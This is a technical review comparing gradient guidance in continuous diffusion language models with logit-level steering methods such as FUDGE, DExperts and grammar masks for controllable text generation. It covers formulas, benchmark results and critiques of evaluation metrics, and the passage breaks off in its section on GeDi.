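# Gradient guidance in continuous diffusion language models compared with steering at the logits

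## How the two kinds of control work

Controllable text generation means making a language model produce text with a property the user chooses, such as a topic, sentiment, length or sentence structure. The direct method is to retrain the model on examples of the property. This takes a new training run for every property and, according to Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022) in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, does not let users combine properties later. The alternative is plug-and-play control, which leaves the language model frozen and adds a separate classifier or scoring model that can be very small. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a 345-million-parameter model with, among other things, a single-layer classifier about 100,000 times smaller.

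A user might ask for a positive restaurant review of 14 words. A model that writes from left to right scores every candidate for the next word. Logit-level steering changes those scores before the model picks each word, raising "excellent" and lowering "cold". A continuous diffusion language model starts with a vector of random numbers at every position and removes noise from all of them together over many steps. At each step, gradient guidance pushes the whole set of vectors in the direction that a sentiment classifier rates as more positive. The model converts the vectors to words only at the end.

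The length requirement is awkward for the first method, because it means estimating after nine words whether the sentence can end in five more. A diffusion model has all its positions available from the start, and Li, Thickstun and colleagues control length without a classifier. Their sample output for a target of 14 is "Browns Cambridge offers Japanese food located near The Sorrento in the city centre.", which reaches 14 only if the full stop counts as a word. The sentence is neutral in tone, so the sentiment requirement would still need a classifier.

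### Choosing the next token

A left-to-right model is called autoregressive: it produces one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-2, the small OpenAI model behind many of the experiments in this field, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

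At every step the network outputs one raw score, a logit, for each item in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities and appends it permanently to the text. Suppose the review so far reads "The food was" and only three continuations are possible: "cold" with a logit of 2, "excellent" with 1 and "late" with 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Dividing all the logits by a temperature below 1 would widen the gaps and make the model more predictable.

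### Denoising a whole sentence

Diffusion models came to text from image generation. In training, the system maps each word to a vector and mixes in random noise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models*, give the usual form of the mixture:

xₜ = aₜ x₀ + bₜ ε

Here x₀ stands for the clean word vectors, ε for fresh Gaussian noise and t for the noise level. As t rises, the share of the clean vectors in xₜ shrinks until almost only noise remains. The network receives xₜ and t and is trained to predict the clean vectors (or an equivalent quantity, such as the noise) by minimizing the squared error.

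Generation runs the process backwards. The system starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the clean vectors and moves to a slightly less noisy state. Diffusion-LM, built by Li, Thickstun and colleagues, represents a restaurant review as 64 positions with 16 numbers each and generates it in 200 such steps. The last operation is rounding, which maps each finished vector to a vocabulary item, normally the most probable one. The first versions of Diffusion-LM often produced vectors that did not correspond to any single word, and its designers had to change the training objective to fix this.

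Flow models are closely related to diffusion models. They learn a velocity, meaning a direction and speed of travel from noise to text, and follow it along a deterministic path. Time t runs from 0 for noise to 1 for text, the reverse of its direction in diffusion models, and the velocity at state x is (estimate of the clean text − x) / (1 − t).

The continuous space need not consist of learned word vectors. *Flow Map Language Models* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) represents each token as a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, set to 1 for the token itself and 0 for all others, and rounds by taking the largest entry. The paper proves that the best possible denoiser for this representation outputs the probability of every token at each position, given the noisy state. A continuous model can therefore contain ordinary token probabilities, which it uses to compute the direction of each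 step without sampling tokens from them during generation.

### Bayes' rule and its two approximations

Both methods of control aim at the same distribution, which follows from Bayes' rule:

p(text | control) ∝ p(text) × p(control | text)

The first factor comes from the language model and favours fluent text. The second comes from the classifier and favours text that meets the request. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so turning the product into probabilities requires dividing it by its sum over every possible text. For 14 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 6 × 10⁶⁵ texts. One could instead let the frozen model write reviews and keep only those that meet the request. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) accepts this as correct in principle but warns that it may be highly inefficient, which seems likely for any request that the model rarely satisfies by chance.

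Logit-level steering avoids the sum by applying Bayes' rule to one token at a time:

p(next token | prefix, control) ∝ p(next token | prefix) × p(control | prefix + next token)

The sum now runs only over the vocabulary. Suppose a classifier gives the review a 10% chance of turning out positive after "cold", 90% after "excellent" and 20% after "late". Multiplying these by the model's 67%, 24% and 9% and rescaling gives 22%, 72% and 6%, so "excellent" is now more likely than "cold". Adding the logarithm of the classifier's probability to each logit before the softmax has the same effect, which is why the method is called steering at the logits.

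The formula involves no approximation. If the classifier gave the true probability that the finished text would satisfy the control, sampling token by token would reproduce p(text | control) exactly. The error arises because the classifier has to predict from a review's first few words whether the finished review will satisfy the control.

Gradient guidance gets rid of the sum by another route. The gradient of a function is the direction in which the function rises fastest. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule, and then gradients with respect to the model's continuous state, gives

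∇ log p(state | control) = ∇ log p(state) + ∇ log p(control | state)

The impossible sum has gone, since it does not depend on the state and its gradient is zero. The denoiser already supplies the first term on the right, and the classifier supplies the second by backpropagation, the same calculation that computes gradients in training. Dilip, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Language Flow*, write the resulting update in a general form for flow models:

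guided velocity = v + λD

The model's own velocity is v, the guidance vector is D, and λ is the guidance strength. With a classifier, D is the gradient of log p(control | state), up to a scale factor that depends on the noise level. Another choice of D is classifier-free guidance, which uses the difference between the model's output with and without the condition. The model must have learned the condition in training, so this method is not plug-and-play.

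Gradient guidance makes different approximations from steering at the logits. The classifier has to score partly denoised vectors, so Li, Thickstun and colleagues train theirs on noisy states rather than finished text. They also assume that the control depends only on the new state, not the previous one. The process takes a limited number of steps, and rounding to tokens comes after the last gradient update. The classifier must also be differentiable with respect to the state. A program that counts words has no useful gradient, but a logit-level method could still use it, because it can multiply a candidate token's probability by any number it can compute for that token.

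In either scheme, the user can strengthen the control by raising the classifier's probability to a power γ, which multiplies the log-probability, or its gradient, by γ. In the restaurant example, γ = 2 raises "excellent" from 72% to 95%. Setting γ to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives Bayes' rule. Values above 1 target a more extreme distribution, and Yang and Klein, who mention the option, decline to use it for that reason. If the user supplies a reward r instead of a classifier, r replaces γ log p(control | text) in the formula, and the target becomes p(text) × exp(r), the reward-tilted distribution.

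### Discrete diffusion, and two contrasts that are easy to confuse

Discrete diffusion language models corrupt the tokens themselves rather than continuous vectors, either by masking tokens or by swapping them for random ones, and learn to restore them. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes the standard design, in which the network predicts logits over the clean tokens at every denoising step. The model samples tokens from the resulting probabilities, and the next step starts from the partly restored text. A restored token normally stays fixed in the masked version, but later steps can still change it in the random-token version. Well-known large diffusion language models are discrete, including the open LLaDA and Dream and the commercial Mercury and Gemini Diffusion.

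Since these models expose token probabilities, logit-level steering works on them as well. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the probability of each candidate token at each position by the classifier's probability raised to the power γ, and then rescales. It treats the positions as independent within a step to keep the sum manageable. Even so, a text of 14 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 needs 700,000 classifier evaluations per denoising step, so the paper also offers a shortcut that estimates all of them from one gradient. The shortcut is still logit-level steering, because it uses the gradient to change token probabilities rather than a continuous state. The guidance experiments covered DNA, small molecules and discretised images, so they show that the mechanism works but provide little evidence about prose.

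The choice between gradient guidance and logit-level steering is separate from the choice between diffusion and autoregressive models. PPLM, by Dathathri and colleagues, applies gradient guidance to an autoregressive model. Before each token, it takes several gradient steps on the model's stored internal activations and then recomputes the logits. Schiff and colleagues describe their method, D-CBG, as an adaptation to diffusion models of FUDGE, Yang and Klein's token-reweighting system. They compare it to how an earlier method, NOS, adapted PPLM's mechanism to diffusion models.

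| Model | A gradient moves a continuous state | Token probabilities change before the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | PPLM | FUDGE |
| Discrete diffusion | NOS | D-CBG |
| Continuous diffusion | Diffusion-LM | Conceivable where the denoiser outputs token probabilities |

When Li, Thickstun and colleagues compared Diffusion-LM with FUDGE, they changed both the kind of model and the kind of control, so the size of the gap in their results does not by itself show which change produced it.

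### Measuring the result

Control success is the share of outputs that meet the requested property under a stated test, or their average score on that test. For length, Li, Thickstun and colleagues accept anything within two words of the target, so a 12-word review satisfies a request for 14. For syntax, they run a parser over the output and compare the trees. How much a result means depends on how accurate the test is. Yang and Klein's rule-based checker for rhyming couplets passed 44% of FUDGE's lines and only 45% of Shakespeare's. If the classifier that steered the text also grades it, a high score may mean only that the steering fitted that classifier. An external verifier, one that took no part in guidance, gives better evidence.

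Generative perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a second language model, usually GPT-2 large. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

exp( average of −log p(token | preceding tokens) )

A score of 20 means that the second model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The score measures how predictable the text is to that model, though researchers usually read a lower score as a sign of more fluent text. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 512 samples of real web text at 15.14. When they built each text from one passage and its repetition, the score fell to 4.63. Unusual writing scores higher. In Yang and Klein's test, Shakespeare's couplet lines scored 333.8, against 44.3 for unsteered GPT-2. Scores from different studies are rarely comparable because the second model differs.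 Li, Thickstun and colleagues, for example, use a fine-tuned GPT-2 and call the result lm-score.

Unigram entropy is the usual check for repetition. It takes the share p of each distinct token in a text and computes −Σ p log p, which is zero when the text repeats a single token and rises as the vocabulary becomes more varied. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, find that most real web text lies between 5.2 and 5.7. The measure doesn't depend on word order or on whether a model writes the same thing every time. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, exploited both gaps with a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens. It scored an entropy of 5.93 and a generative perplexity of 19.6, slightly better on both than Plaid, a real diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result from good prose by copying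 one well-chosen passage 512 times, which scored a perplexity of 6.43 and an entropy of 5.735.

Even honest comparisons can go wrong, because Pynadath and colleagues show that perplexity depends on entropy as well as on how far the model is from the reference distribution. At a fixed distance, a drop of 0.3 in entropy cuts perplexity by about a quarter, and small changes of temperature reversed the ranking of three diffusion models. They recommend running each model at many temperatures and comparing perplexity at equal entropy. The web-text range doesn't apply to very short texts. A 14-token review, for example, can have an entropy of at most log 14, or about 2.64, which it reaches when every token is different.

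## The case for guiding continuous states

By 2022, users could steer a frozen autoregressive model towards a sentiment or a topic but had little success controlling sentence structure. Li and colleagues, who built Diffusion-LM to address this problem, attribute the difficulty to the fixed order of generation. A syntax tree constrains both ends of a sentence at once. Suppose a review must have a three-word subject, a verb and a two-word object. The model has to choose a first word that can begin a three-word subject, and if it gets the subject wrong, it cannot go back and change it.

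Because a diffusion model has every position available from the start, a classifier can score the whole sentence at any step, and its gradient changes all the words together. Li and colleagues believe that this gives control at two scales: at high noise levels the gradient shapes the sentence as a whole, and near the end it adjusts single words. No word is final before rounding, so a later step can repair an earlier mistake. Users can also combine two controls by adding their gradients:

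∇ log p(c₁ | x) + ∇ log p(c₂ | x)

This follows from Bayes' rule if the controls c₁ and c₂ are independent given the state x.

Kim and Do (2025), in *Don't Let It Fade*, show such a process in a trace from a related model. The model had to write a negative text beginning "The pizza", in steps numbered from 200 down to 0. At step 200 it had little more than a long row of "the". By step 160 it had "The pizza and the pizza are not the best", and at step 0 it finished with "The pizza from this place is not the best quality I have ever had". The negative judgment was in place after a fifth of the steps, and the wording took most of the rest. This fits the idea of two scales, but it is a single example. Li and colleagues did not test the idea directly, for instance by guiding only the early steps or only the late ones.

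### PPLM, the forerunner

PPLM had already applied gradient guidance to an autoregressive model, GPT-2. For each token, it takes 3 to 10 gradient steps on the key-value history, the stored record of earlier tokens from which the model computes its next prediction. On their own, these updates soon produce text that satisfies the classifier but reads unnaturally. To keep the text fluent, Dathathri and colleagues reduced the distance between the modified and original output distributions and sampled from a weighted geometric mean of the two.

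Human annotators judged 46.9% of PPLM's samples to be on the requested topic, against 11.1% for unsteered GPT-2 and 35.7% for weighted decoding, an early form of logit-level steering. PPLM's lead over weighted decoding was wider on sentiment, 61.1% against 18.9%, but that version of PPLM also generated several samples and kept the one with the best classifier score. In a separate comparison, this selection alone raised PPLM's sentiment accuracy from 39.6% to 73.7%. Dathathri and colleagues conclude that shifting meaning inside the model works better than reweighting its output. However, weighted decoding was a fairly weak baseline, and FUDGE, a stronger logit-level method, appeared only two years later.

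PPLM could also combine controls, such as politics with a negative tone, each with its own strength. But it generated text from left to right, so the gradient could change how GPT-2 would continue a text but not the words already generated. Its sentiment classifier also worked on an average over all positions, which discards word order and so rules out any control of syntax.

### Diffusion-LM step by step

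Diffusion-LM applies the gradient to a state that covers the whole sentence. It learns its word vectors and denoiser together, because random and pretrained vectors both gave worse results. In the learned space, words with the same part of speech tend to cluster.

To cure the model's difficulty in settling on single words, Li and colleagues changed what the network predicts. In their first design it predicted the next, slightly less noisy state, so the requirement that the end result should match actual words entered the training loss only at the lowest noise levels. They switched to predicting the clean vectors x₀ at every noise level:

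loss = Σₜ E ‖f(xₜ, t) − x₀‖²

Here f is the network's estimate. Two further terms tie the vectors to the vocabulary. One penalises the distance between a word's vector and the network's final estimate, and the other penalises rounding to the wrong word. Predicting the noise instead, as is common in image generation, worked for word vectors with few dimensions but collapsed for those with more.

Generation with control then repeats the following loop 200 times:

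1. The network estimates the clean vectors from the current state xₜ.
2. Optionally, the system replaces each estimate with the nearest word vector. Li and colleagues call this clamping.
3. The system adds noise again, at a slightly lower level, which gives xₜ₋₁.
4. Three gradient updates move xₜ₋₁ towards the requested property.

Clamping makes the model commit to words at intermediate steps, but the noise added afterward lets it choose different ones at the next step. Its inventors suspect that clamping may be unhelpful in the earliest steps, when the model has little basis for choosing words, but they found that using it at every step did not hurt performance much.

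The updates in the fourth step increase the objective

λ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) + log p(c | xₜ₋₁)

Here c is the control, and λ weights the denoiser's term rather than the classifier's, so guidance gets stronger as λ gets smaller. Since p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) is a Gaussian with some mean μ and variance σ², one can work out where the updates are heading. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

xₜ₋₁ = μ + (σ² / λ) ∇ log p(c | xₜ₋₁)

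With λ = 1, this is the most probable state under Bayes' rule. The experiments set λ to 0.1 for syntax spans, 0.01 for semantic content, and 0.0005 for both parts of speech and syntax trees. At 0.0005, the classifier's weight relative to fluency is 2,000 times what it would be under Bayes' rule.

In practice the state may stop well short of that point. The updates use Adagrad, an optimiser that divides each gradient by the accumulated size of the gradients, so no update can move a number by more than the learning rate. For syntax trees the learning rate was 0.2, so the three updates in each round can move a number by at most 0.6 in total. Li and colleagues describe the outcome as a balance between drawing an exact sample from p(text | control) and finding its maximum, comparable to sampling at a low temperature.

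Diffusion-LM's classifiers are much larger than PPLM's single layer. For parts of speech, the classifier is a tagger with the same BERT-base architecture as Diffusion-LM, and it sums the log-probabilities of the requested tags over all words. For syntax trees, it is a parser that scores every span of words as either a particular kind of phrase or no phrase. Summing over all spans gives one score for the whole tree, and the gradient of that score reaches every position.

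### Results on restaurant reviews

Li and colleagues trained an 80-million-parameter Diffusion-LM on E2E, a set of 50,000 short restaurant reviews. For comparison, they trained an autoregressive model with the GPT-2 small architecture and steered it with PPLM and with FUDGE, which acts at the logits. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 separately for each task as a reference for what is achievable without plug-and-play control.

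Five tasks used the reviews. For semantic content, the text had to mention a given value, such as a five-star rating. For parts of speech, it had to follow a given sequence of word classes. For example, "The Twenty Two provides Chinese food" fits determiner, number, number, verb, adjective, noun. For syntax trees, the text had to match a complete parse, and for syntax spans, a certain stretch of words had to form a given type of phrase, such as a verb phrase. The fifth task controlled length. Each task had 200 targets, with 50 samples per target. The table gives control success in per cent (for syntax trees, an F1 score for the overlap between the parses), with the lm-score in brackets. A lower lm-score means more predictable text.

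| Task | PPLM | FUDGE | Diffusion-LM | Fine-tuned, sampling | Fine-tuned, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic content | 9.9 (5.32) | 69.9 (2.83) | 81.2 (2.55) | 72.5 (2.87) | 89.9 (1.78) |
| Parts of speech | – | 27.0 (7.96) | 90.0 (5.16) | 89.5 (4.72) | 93.0 (3.31) |
| Syntax tree | – | 17.9 (3.39) | 86.0 (3.71) | 64.8 (5.72) | 76.4 (3.24) |
| Syntax spans | – | 54.2 (4.03) | 93.8 (2.53) | 26.3 (2.88) | 54.4 (2.19) |
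| Length | – | 46.9 (3.11) | 99.9 (2.16) | 98.1 (3.84) | 100.0 (1.83) |

Diffusion-LM succeeds about 90% of the time on average across the five tasks, compared with 43% for FUDGE. It has the better lm-score on every task except syntax trees. The comparison includes PPLM only on the first task, because PPLM's classifier has no information about position. Li and colleagues suspect that PPLM failed on that task because it suits broad attributes better than a specific demand, such as mentioning a particular restaurant.

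According to "Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation", FUDGE scores poorly because one mistake in the opening words makes the whole request unattainable. The classifier then gives every continuation a low probability, so its scores don't help choose among them. In one syntax-tree example, FUDGE stopped after "Zizzi is a cheap restaurant", far short of the requested structure.

The fine-tuned models help show how much of the gap comes from left-to-right generation itself. They also write from left to right, yet with plain sampling they reach 89.5% on parts of speech and 98.1% on length. An autoregressive model can therefore do both tasks, so FUDGE's trouble with them must come mainly from its forecasts from incomplete text. Syntax trees and spans are better evidence for the argument from global structure. Even after training directly on these tasks, the fine-tuned models scored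 only 64.8 and 26.3 with sampling, and they still scored below Diffusion-LM when they used beam search, which tracks several candidate sentences at once. The claim that Diffusion-LM matches or beats fine-tuning on every classifier-guided task is slightly overstated, because fine-tuning with beam search wins by almost nine points on semantic content.

Only four of the six tasks test gradient guidance, because Diffusion-LM handled length and infilling without a classifier. Length produced the most lopsided result, 99.9% against 46.9%. In infilling, the model writes a sentence to connect two given ones. At every step the system inserts suitably noised versions of the known sentences and denoises only the gap. It generates a set of candidates this way and picks the one most similar to the rest. On BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with reference sentences, this scored 7.1, against 1.6 and 1.8 for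 two earlier methods, DELOREAN and COLD, which optimise a continuous version of an autoregressive model's output. An autoregressive model trained specifically for infilling scored 6.7, and human raters found no significant difference between that model and Diffusion-LM. The length and infilling results support the case for having all positions available at once.

The evidence for repair is an example. Given a long syntax tree, Diffusion-LM wrote "Zizzi is a pub providing family friendly Indian food Its customer rating is low". The phrase "family friendly Indian food" is one word longer than the tree specified, but the model omitted the conjunction that should have followed, so the second half of the sentence matched the tree again. Li and colleagues regard this ability to compensate for a failed phrase as a key difference from fine-tuning. However, the mistake itself remains in the text.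 Neither the example nor the success rates show whether Diffusion-LM often corrects a wrong word during denoising.

The semantic content test is also lenient because it checks only that the requested value appears. A request for Italian food produced "Loch Fyne is Italian Japanese restaurant that is kid friendly", which passes.

### Combined controls and human ratings

Li and colleagues tested combinations of controls by asking for a semantic value and a syntactic structure in the same sentence. The fine-tuned entry in this table comes from multiplying the predictions of two separately fine-tuned models.

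| Combination | Method | Semantic success | Syntactic success | lm-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value + syntax tree | FUDGE | 61.7 | 15.4 | 3.52 |
| | Diffusion-LM | 69.8 | 74.8 | 5.92 |
| | Fine-tuned pair | 61.7 | 29.2 | 2.77 |
| Value + parts of speech | FUDGE | 64.5 | 24.1 | 3.52 |
| | Diffusion-LM | 63.7 | 69.1 | 3.46 |
| | Fine-tuned pair | 29.4 | 10.5 | 2.97 |

Diffusion-LM keeps most of its syntactic control in both cases, but its text is considerably less fluent in the combination with a syntax tree, where its lm-score rises to 5.92 from 3.71 for the tree alone. The combination with parts of speech shows no such loss of fluency compared with FUDGE. The two success rates were measured separately, so they don't show how many sentences met both requests.

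Logit-level methods can combine controls just as easily, by adding the log-probabilities of two classifiers. FUDGE's success rate on semantic control falls only slightly with a syntactic control added, from 69.9% alone to 61.7% and 64.5% in the combinations. It fails on the syntactic control because it already failed on syntax alone. The experiment therefore shows that Diffusion-LM keeps its advantage on syntax when a second control is added, but it gives no reason to think that gradients combine better than logits.

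Human raters judging fluency preferred Diffusion-LM's sentence to FUDGE's in 26.7% of 150 comparisons, preferred FUDGE's in 8.0%, and found the rest similar. The figures against fine-tuned sampling were 24.0% and 8.0%. All these comparisons used the semantic-content task, where Diffusion-LM's lm-score was already good. Nobody rated its output for the syntax-tree or combined-control tasks, where human ratings would have been more informative.

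### Speed and likelihood

Guided generation of 50 reviews took Diffusion-LM about 80 seconds and FUDGE about 50. PPLM took 4,800 seconds, but it generated samples one at a time while the other two worked in batches, so the claim that Diffusion-LM is 60 times faster than PPLM overstates its advantage. Without control, Diffusion-LM took 5.6 seconds and the autoregressive model 0.7. Guidance therefore accounts for most of the 80 seconds, since it requires evaluating the classifier and its gradient 600 times. Kim and Do later found that Diffusion-LM, using 200 steps, took 14.7 times as long to decode as plain GPT-2. DExperts, a logit-level method that contrasts two small language models, one trained on desirable text and the other on undesirable, took 2.6 times as long as GPT-2.

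Training used 2,000 steps rather than 200. Cutting the number did little harm on restaurant reviews but lowered quality on ROCStories, a collection of 98,000 five-sentence stories with a larger vocabulary. Even with all 2,000 steps, the model could still write nonsense, such as a story in which a woman on her way to a football game "realized she forgot her hand".

Li and colleagues acknowledge that Diffusion-LM has higher perplexity, decodes much more slowly and trains more slowly. Perplexity here measures how well the model predicts real text, rather than how predictable its own output is. On restaurant reviews, the average negative log-probability per token was at most 2.28 for Diffusion-LM, against 1.77 for a comparable autoregressive model, and on the stories it was 3.88 against 3.05. Lower is better, and the difference of 0.83 on the stories means that perplexity is about 2.3 times as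 high. This is compatible with the good lm-scores, because a model can write predictable reviews and still assign low probabilities to many real ones.

They report that scaling partly closes the gap, since a larger diffusion model with 8 million extra synthetic stories reached 3.10. But the small autoregressive model improved to 2.41 with the same stories, so the gap shrank only from 0.83 to 0.69, and the diffusion model needed about three times as many parameters to reach its score. These figures give little support to their hope that follow-up work would make the approach compelling at scale.

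### Later tests on syntax and sentiment

Later results on syntax are mostly consistent with the original one but don't independently confirm it. In *A Cheaper and Better Diffusion Language Model with Soft-Masked Noise*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a continuous model that adds noise to the most informative words first, so it learns to generate easy words before hard ones. They steered it with classifier gradients on the same five review tasks and obtained 86.6 on syntax trees, or 89.7 with word representations from BERT, a pretrained language model. Their figures for PPLM, FUDGE and the original Diffusion-LM are identical to those from 2022, so the team probably copied them.

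Chen and colleagues did run one new version of Diffusion-LM, also with BERT representations. It scored 82.3 on syntax trees, 86.2 on parts of speech and 89.3 on spans. These scores are somewhat below the original's but far above FUDGE's published ones, and this run is the closest thing to a replication of the syntax results. Kim and Do's own gradient-guided model scored 93.1 on trees, but they too compared it with Diffusion-LM figures taken from the 2022 paper.

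Diffusion-LM's six control tasks did not include sentiment. Li and colleagues mention it mainly as something that plug-and-play methods for autoregressive models could already control. The literature nonetheless often credits diffusion models with controlling both sentiment and syntactic structure. *Language Rectified Flow* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), for example, cites earlier successes with both before reporting gains for a flow model on three fine-grained control tasks.

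Later work has filled this gap, partly with hybrids of diffusion and autoregressive models. In *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling*, Lovelace, Kishore and colleagues (2024) argue that a simple linear classifier can steer text diffusion towards a sentiment. They concede that text diffusion has higher perplexity, and use an autoregressive model to generate the text. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026), which also uses a hybrid, reports a better trade-off between control and fluency than DExperts on sentiment and toxicity.

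The best evidence for continuous diffusion on its own comes from Kim and Do, who retrained Diffusion-LM on general web text at 330 million parameters and compared it with autoregressive models of the same size. They measured sentiment with three classifiers that were not used for guidance. GeDi, like DExperts, reweights tokens with a small language model trained for the attribute. TTA-Diffusion is Kim and Do's own system. Perplexity is in brackets, and lower toxicity scores are better.

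| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Topic accuracy | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 42.6 (201.1) | – | 30.6 (107.4) |
| GeDi | 79.9 (98.6) | 96.4 (55.6) | 22.0 (98.8) |
| DExperts | 83.2 (31.8) | 94.5 (59.9) | 15.1 (48.0) |
| Diffusion-LM | 72.8 (89.3) | 63.1 (135.6) | 21.8 (131.2) |
| TTA-Diffusion, 200 steps | 94.7 (20.5) | 85.8 (58.8) | 12.2 (40.6) |

On these broad attributes, Diffusion-LM easily beats PPLM but does worse than DExperts on every measure of control and perplexity. The comparison may understate Diffusion-LM's performance somewhat. Training was unstable, so Kim and Do had to pick a checkpoint that produced coherent text, and in the toxicity test Diffusion-LM generated without the prompts that most of the other systems received. Still, these details probably don't explain a deficit of more than 30 points on topic. Diffusion-LM's advantage may disappear because a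 few well-chosen words can establish a topic, so global structure and repair matter less.

TTA-Diffusion shows that gradient guidance can outperform logit steering on sentiment control with a different model. It represents each token as a vector over the whole vocabulary. At each step, it moves that vector along the classifier's gradient, then samples a token and converts it back into a vector, so its guidance is less purely continuous than Diffusion-LM's. For topic control, it needed 1,000 steps to match DExperts at 94.6%.

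Kim and Do designed it because later steps that can repair a bad word can also overwrite a good one. In one example, guidance had produced "clean" for a positive text, and a later step changed it to "dirty". They call this update-forgetting and measured it on TESS, a model of the same vocabulary-vector type. After each guided update, they identified the five tokens with the largest classifier gradients, ran the next denoising step and checked the classifier's confidence in the requested sentiment. Confidence fell by 3–4% on average, and often by more than 10% when the step had changed at least three of the five tokens. Synonyms made up only 1–5% of the changes, so harmless paraphrase does not explain them.

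Their remedy gives each token its own noise level:

tᵢ = αt + (1 − α)(1 − gᵢ)t

Here t is the noise level of the whole sentence, gᵢ is the size of the classifier's gradient at token i, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that Kim and Do set to 0.6. A token with a larger gradient gets less noise, so it changes less in the next step. This protects the guided words but leaves less freedom to revise them. When Kim and Do applied the method to Diffusion-LM, sentiment accuracy rose from 72.8% to 75.6% and perplexity fell from 89.3 to 77.9, but it was still well behind DExperts.

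## The case for steering at the logits

In Kim and Do's tests, DExperts beat Diffusion-LM on sentiment, topic and toxicity without touching the language model's internal state. It only adds a number to each logit before the model draws a token. Every logit-level method does this in some form:

adjusted logit = z + b

Here z is the model's own logit for a token and b is the correction. Because the softmax exponentiates, adding b multiplies the token's probability by exp(b) before rescaling. The methods differ in how they calculate b, which can range from a constant the user chooses to the output of a second language model.

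### Bans and biases

Suppose a review has reached "The food was" and the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.6, "fine" 0.3 and "superb" 0.1. Setting b to −∞ for "cold" means the model will never draw that token at this point, since exp(−∞) is zero. The softmax rescales the other two probabilities in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25. Banning a word may require banning several tokens, though, because a model can often spell "cold" from smaller pieces.

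A finite b is a bias, which makes a token more or less likely whatever the context. Such a bias controls topic poorly. Yang and Klein tried it as a baseline, adding a constant to the logit of every word on a topic list. The resulting texts contained an average of 0.14 related words from a separate list, compared with 0.22 for unsteered GPT-2. The biased model often just repeated the listed words, and human raters gave its fluency 2.50 out of 5.

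### Grammar masks

A grammar mask is a set of bans that the system recalculates before every token:

q(v | prefix) ∝ p(v | prefix) × 1[prefix + v]

The last factor is 1 if some continuation of the prefix plus token v would satisfy the grammar, and 0 otherwise. The grammar is usually that of a formal language, such as the database language SQL, rather than English. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes an incremental parser that reads the text so far and returns the permitted next tokens. Any decoding method, such as sampling or beam search, can then select from them.

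Parsers and language models divide text differently, which complicates grammar masking. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator called "bvand". The grammar treats it as one symbol, but a model may write it as "b", "v" and further pieces, so the system must also track progress inside the symbol. Earlier tools took tens of minutes to match model tokens to grammar symbols for common grammars. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) presented a method that made this preparation almost 18 times faster. Grammar masks are now an ordinary feature of SGLang and vLLM, two programs for running large language models.

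### Reweighting by a classifier of the prefix

Nobody can write a grammar that accepts only positive reviews, so FUDGE replaces the mask's yes or no with a classifier's probability, using the token-by-token form of Bayes' rule. Suppose the classifier gives the review a 0.1 chance of ending up positive after "cold", 0.5 after "fine" and 0.8 after "superb". The calculation is then as follows.

| Token | Model | Classifier | Product | After reweighting | After banning "cold" |
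|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| superb | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The products sum to 0.29, and dividing each by that total gives the reweighted probabilities. "Cold" should remain possible, and it does, because a review can begin with cold food and still end happily.

Yang and Klein train the classifier on the beginnings of labeled texts, cut at every position. Each fragment keeps the label of the full text, so the classifier learns to predict how a text will turn out. In one test, the system had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear" immediately, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. To save time, FUDGE scores only the language model's 200 most likely tokens.

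Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with PPLM on the same language model, GPT-2 Medium, so their comparison isolates the effect of the kind of control better than Li and colleagues' does. On topic control, FUDGE averaged 0.59 related words per text and PPLM 0.48. Human raters found 74% of FUDGE's texts on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate all 420 texts, while PPLM took a few hours.

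PPLM never succeeded on couplets. However, its classifiers had to detect metre and rhyme from GPT-2's last hidden layer, where that information seems hard to extract, while FUDGE's classifiers took the text itself as input. The couplet result may reflect this difference in inputs more than the use of gradients. *CtrlDiff* (Huang and Tang, 2025), like the work of Schiff and colleagues, applies this kind of reweighting to discrete diffusion.

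### Reweighting by small language models

An ordinary classifier has to read each candidate continuation separately. GeDi, by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoids this by using a small language model that can write in two modes, such as positive and negative. Bayes' rule turns its predictions into a classifier:

p(c | text) = P(c) p(text | c) / [P(c) p(text | c) + P(c̄) p(text | c̄)]

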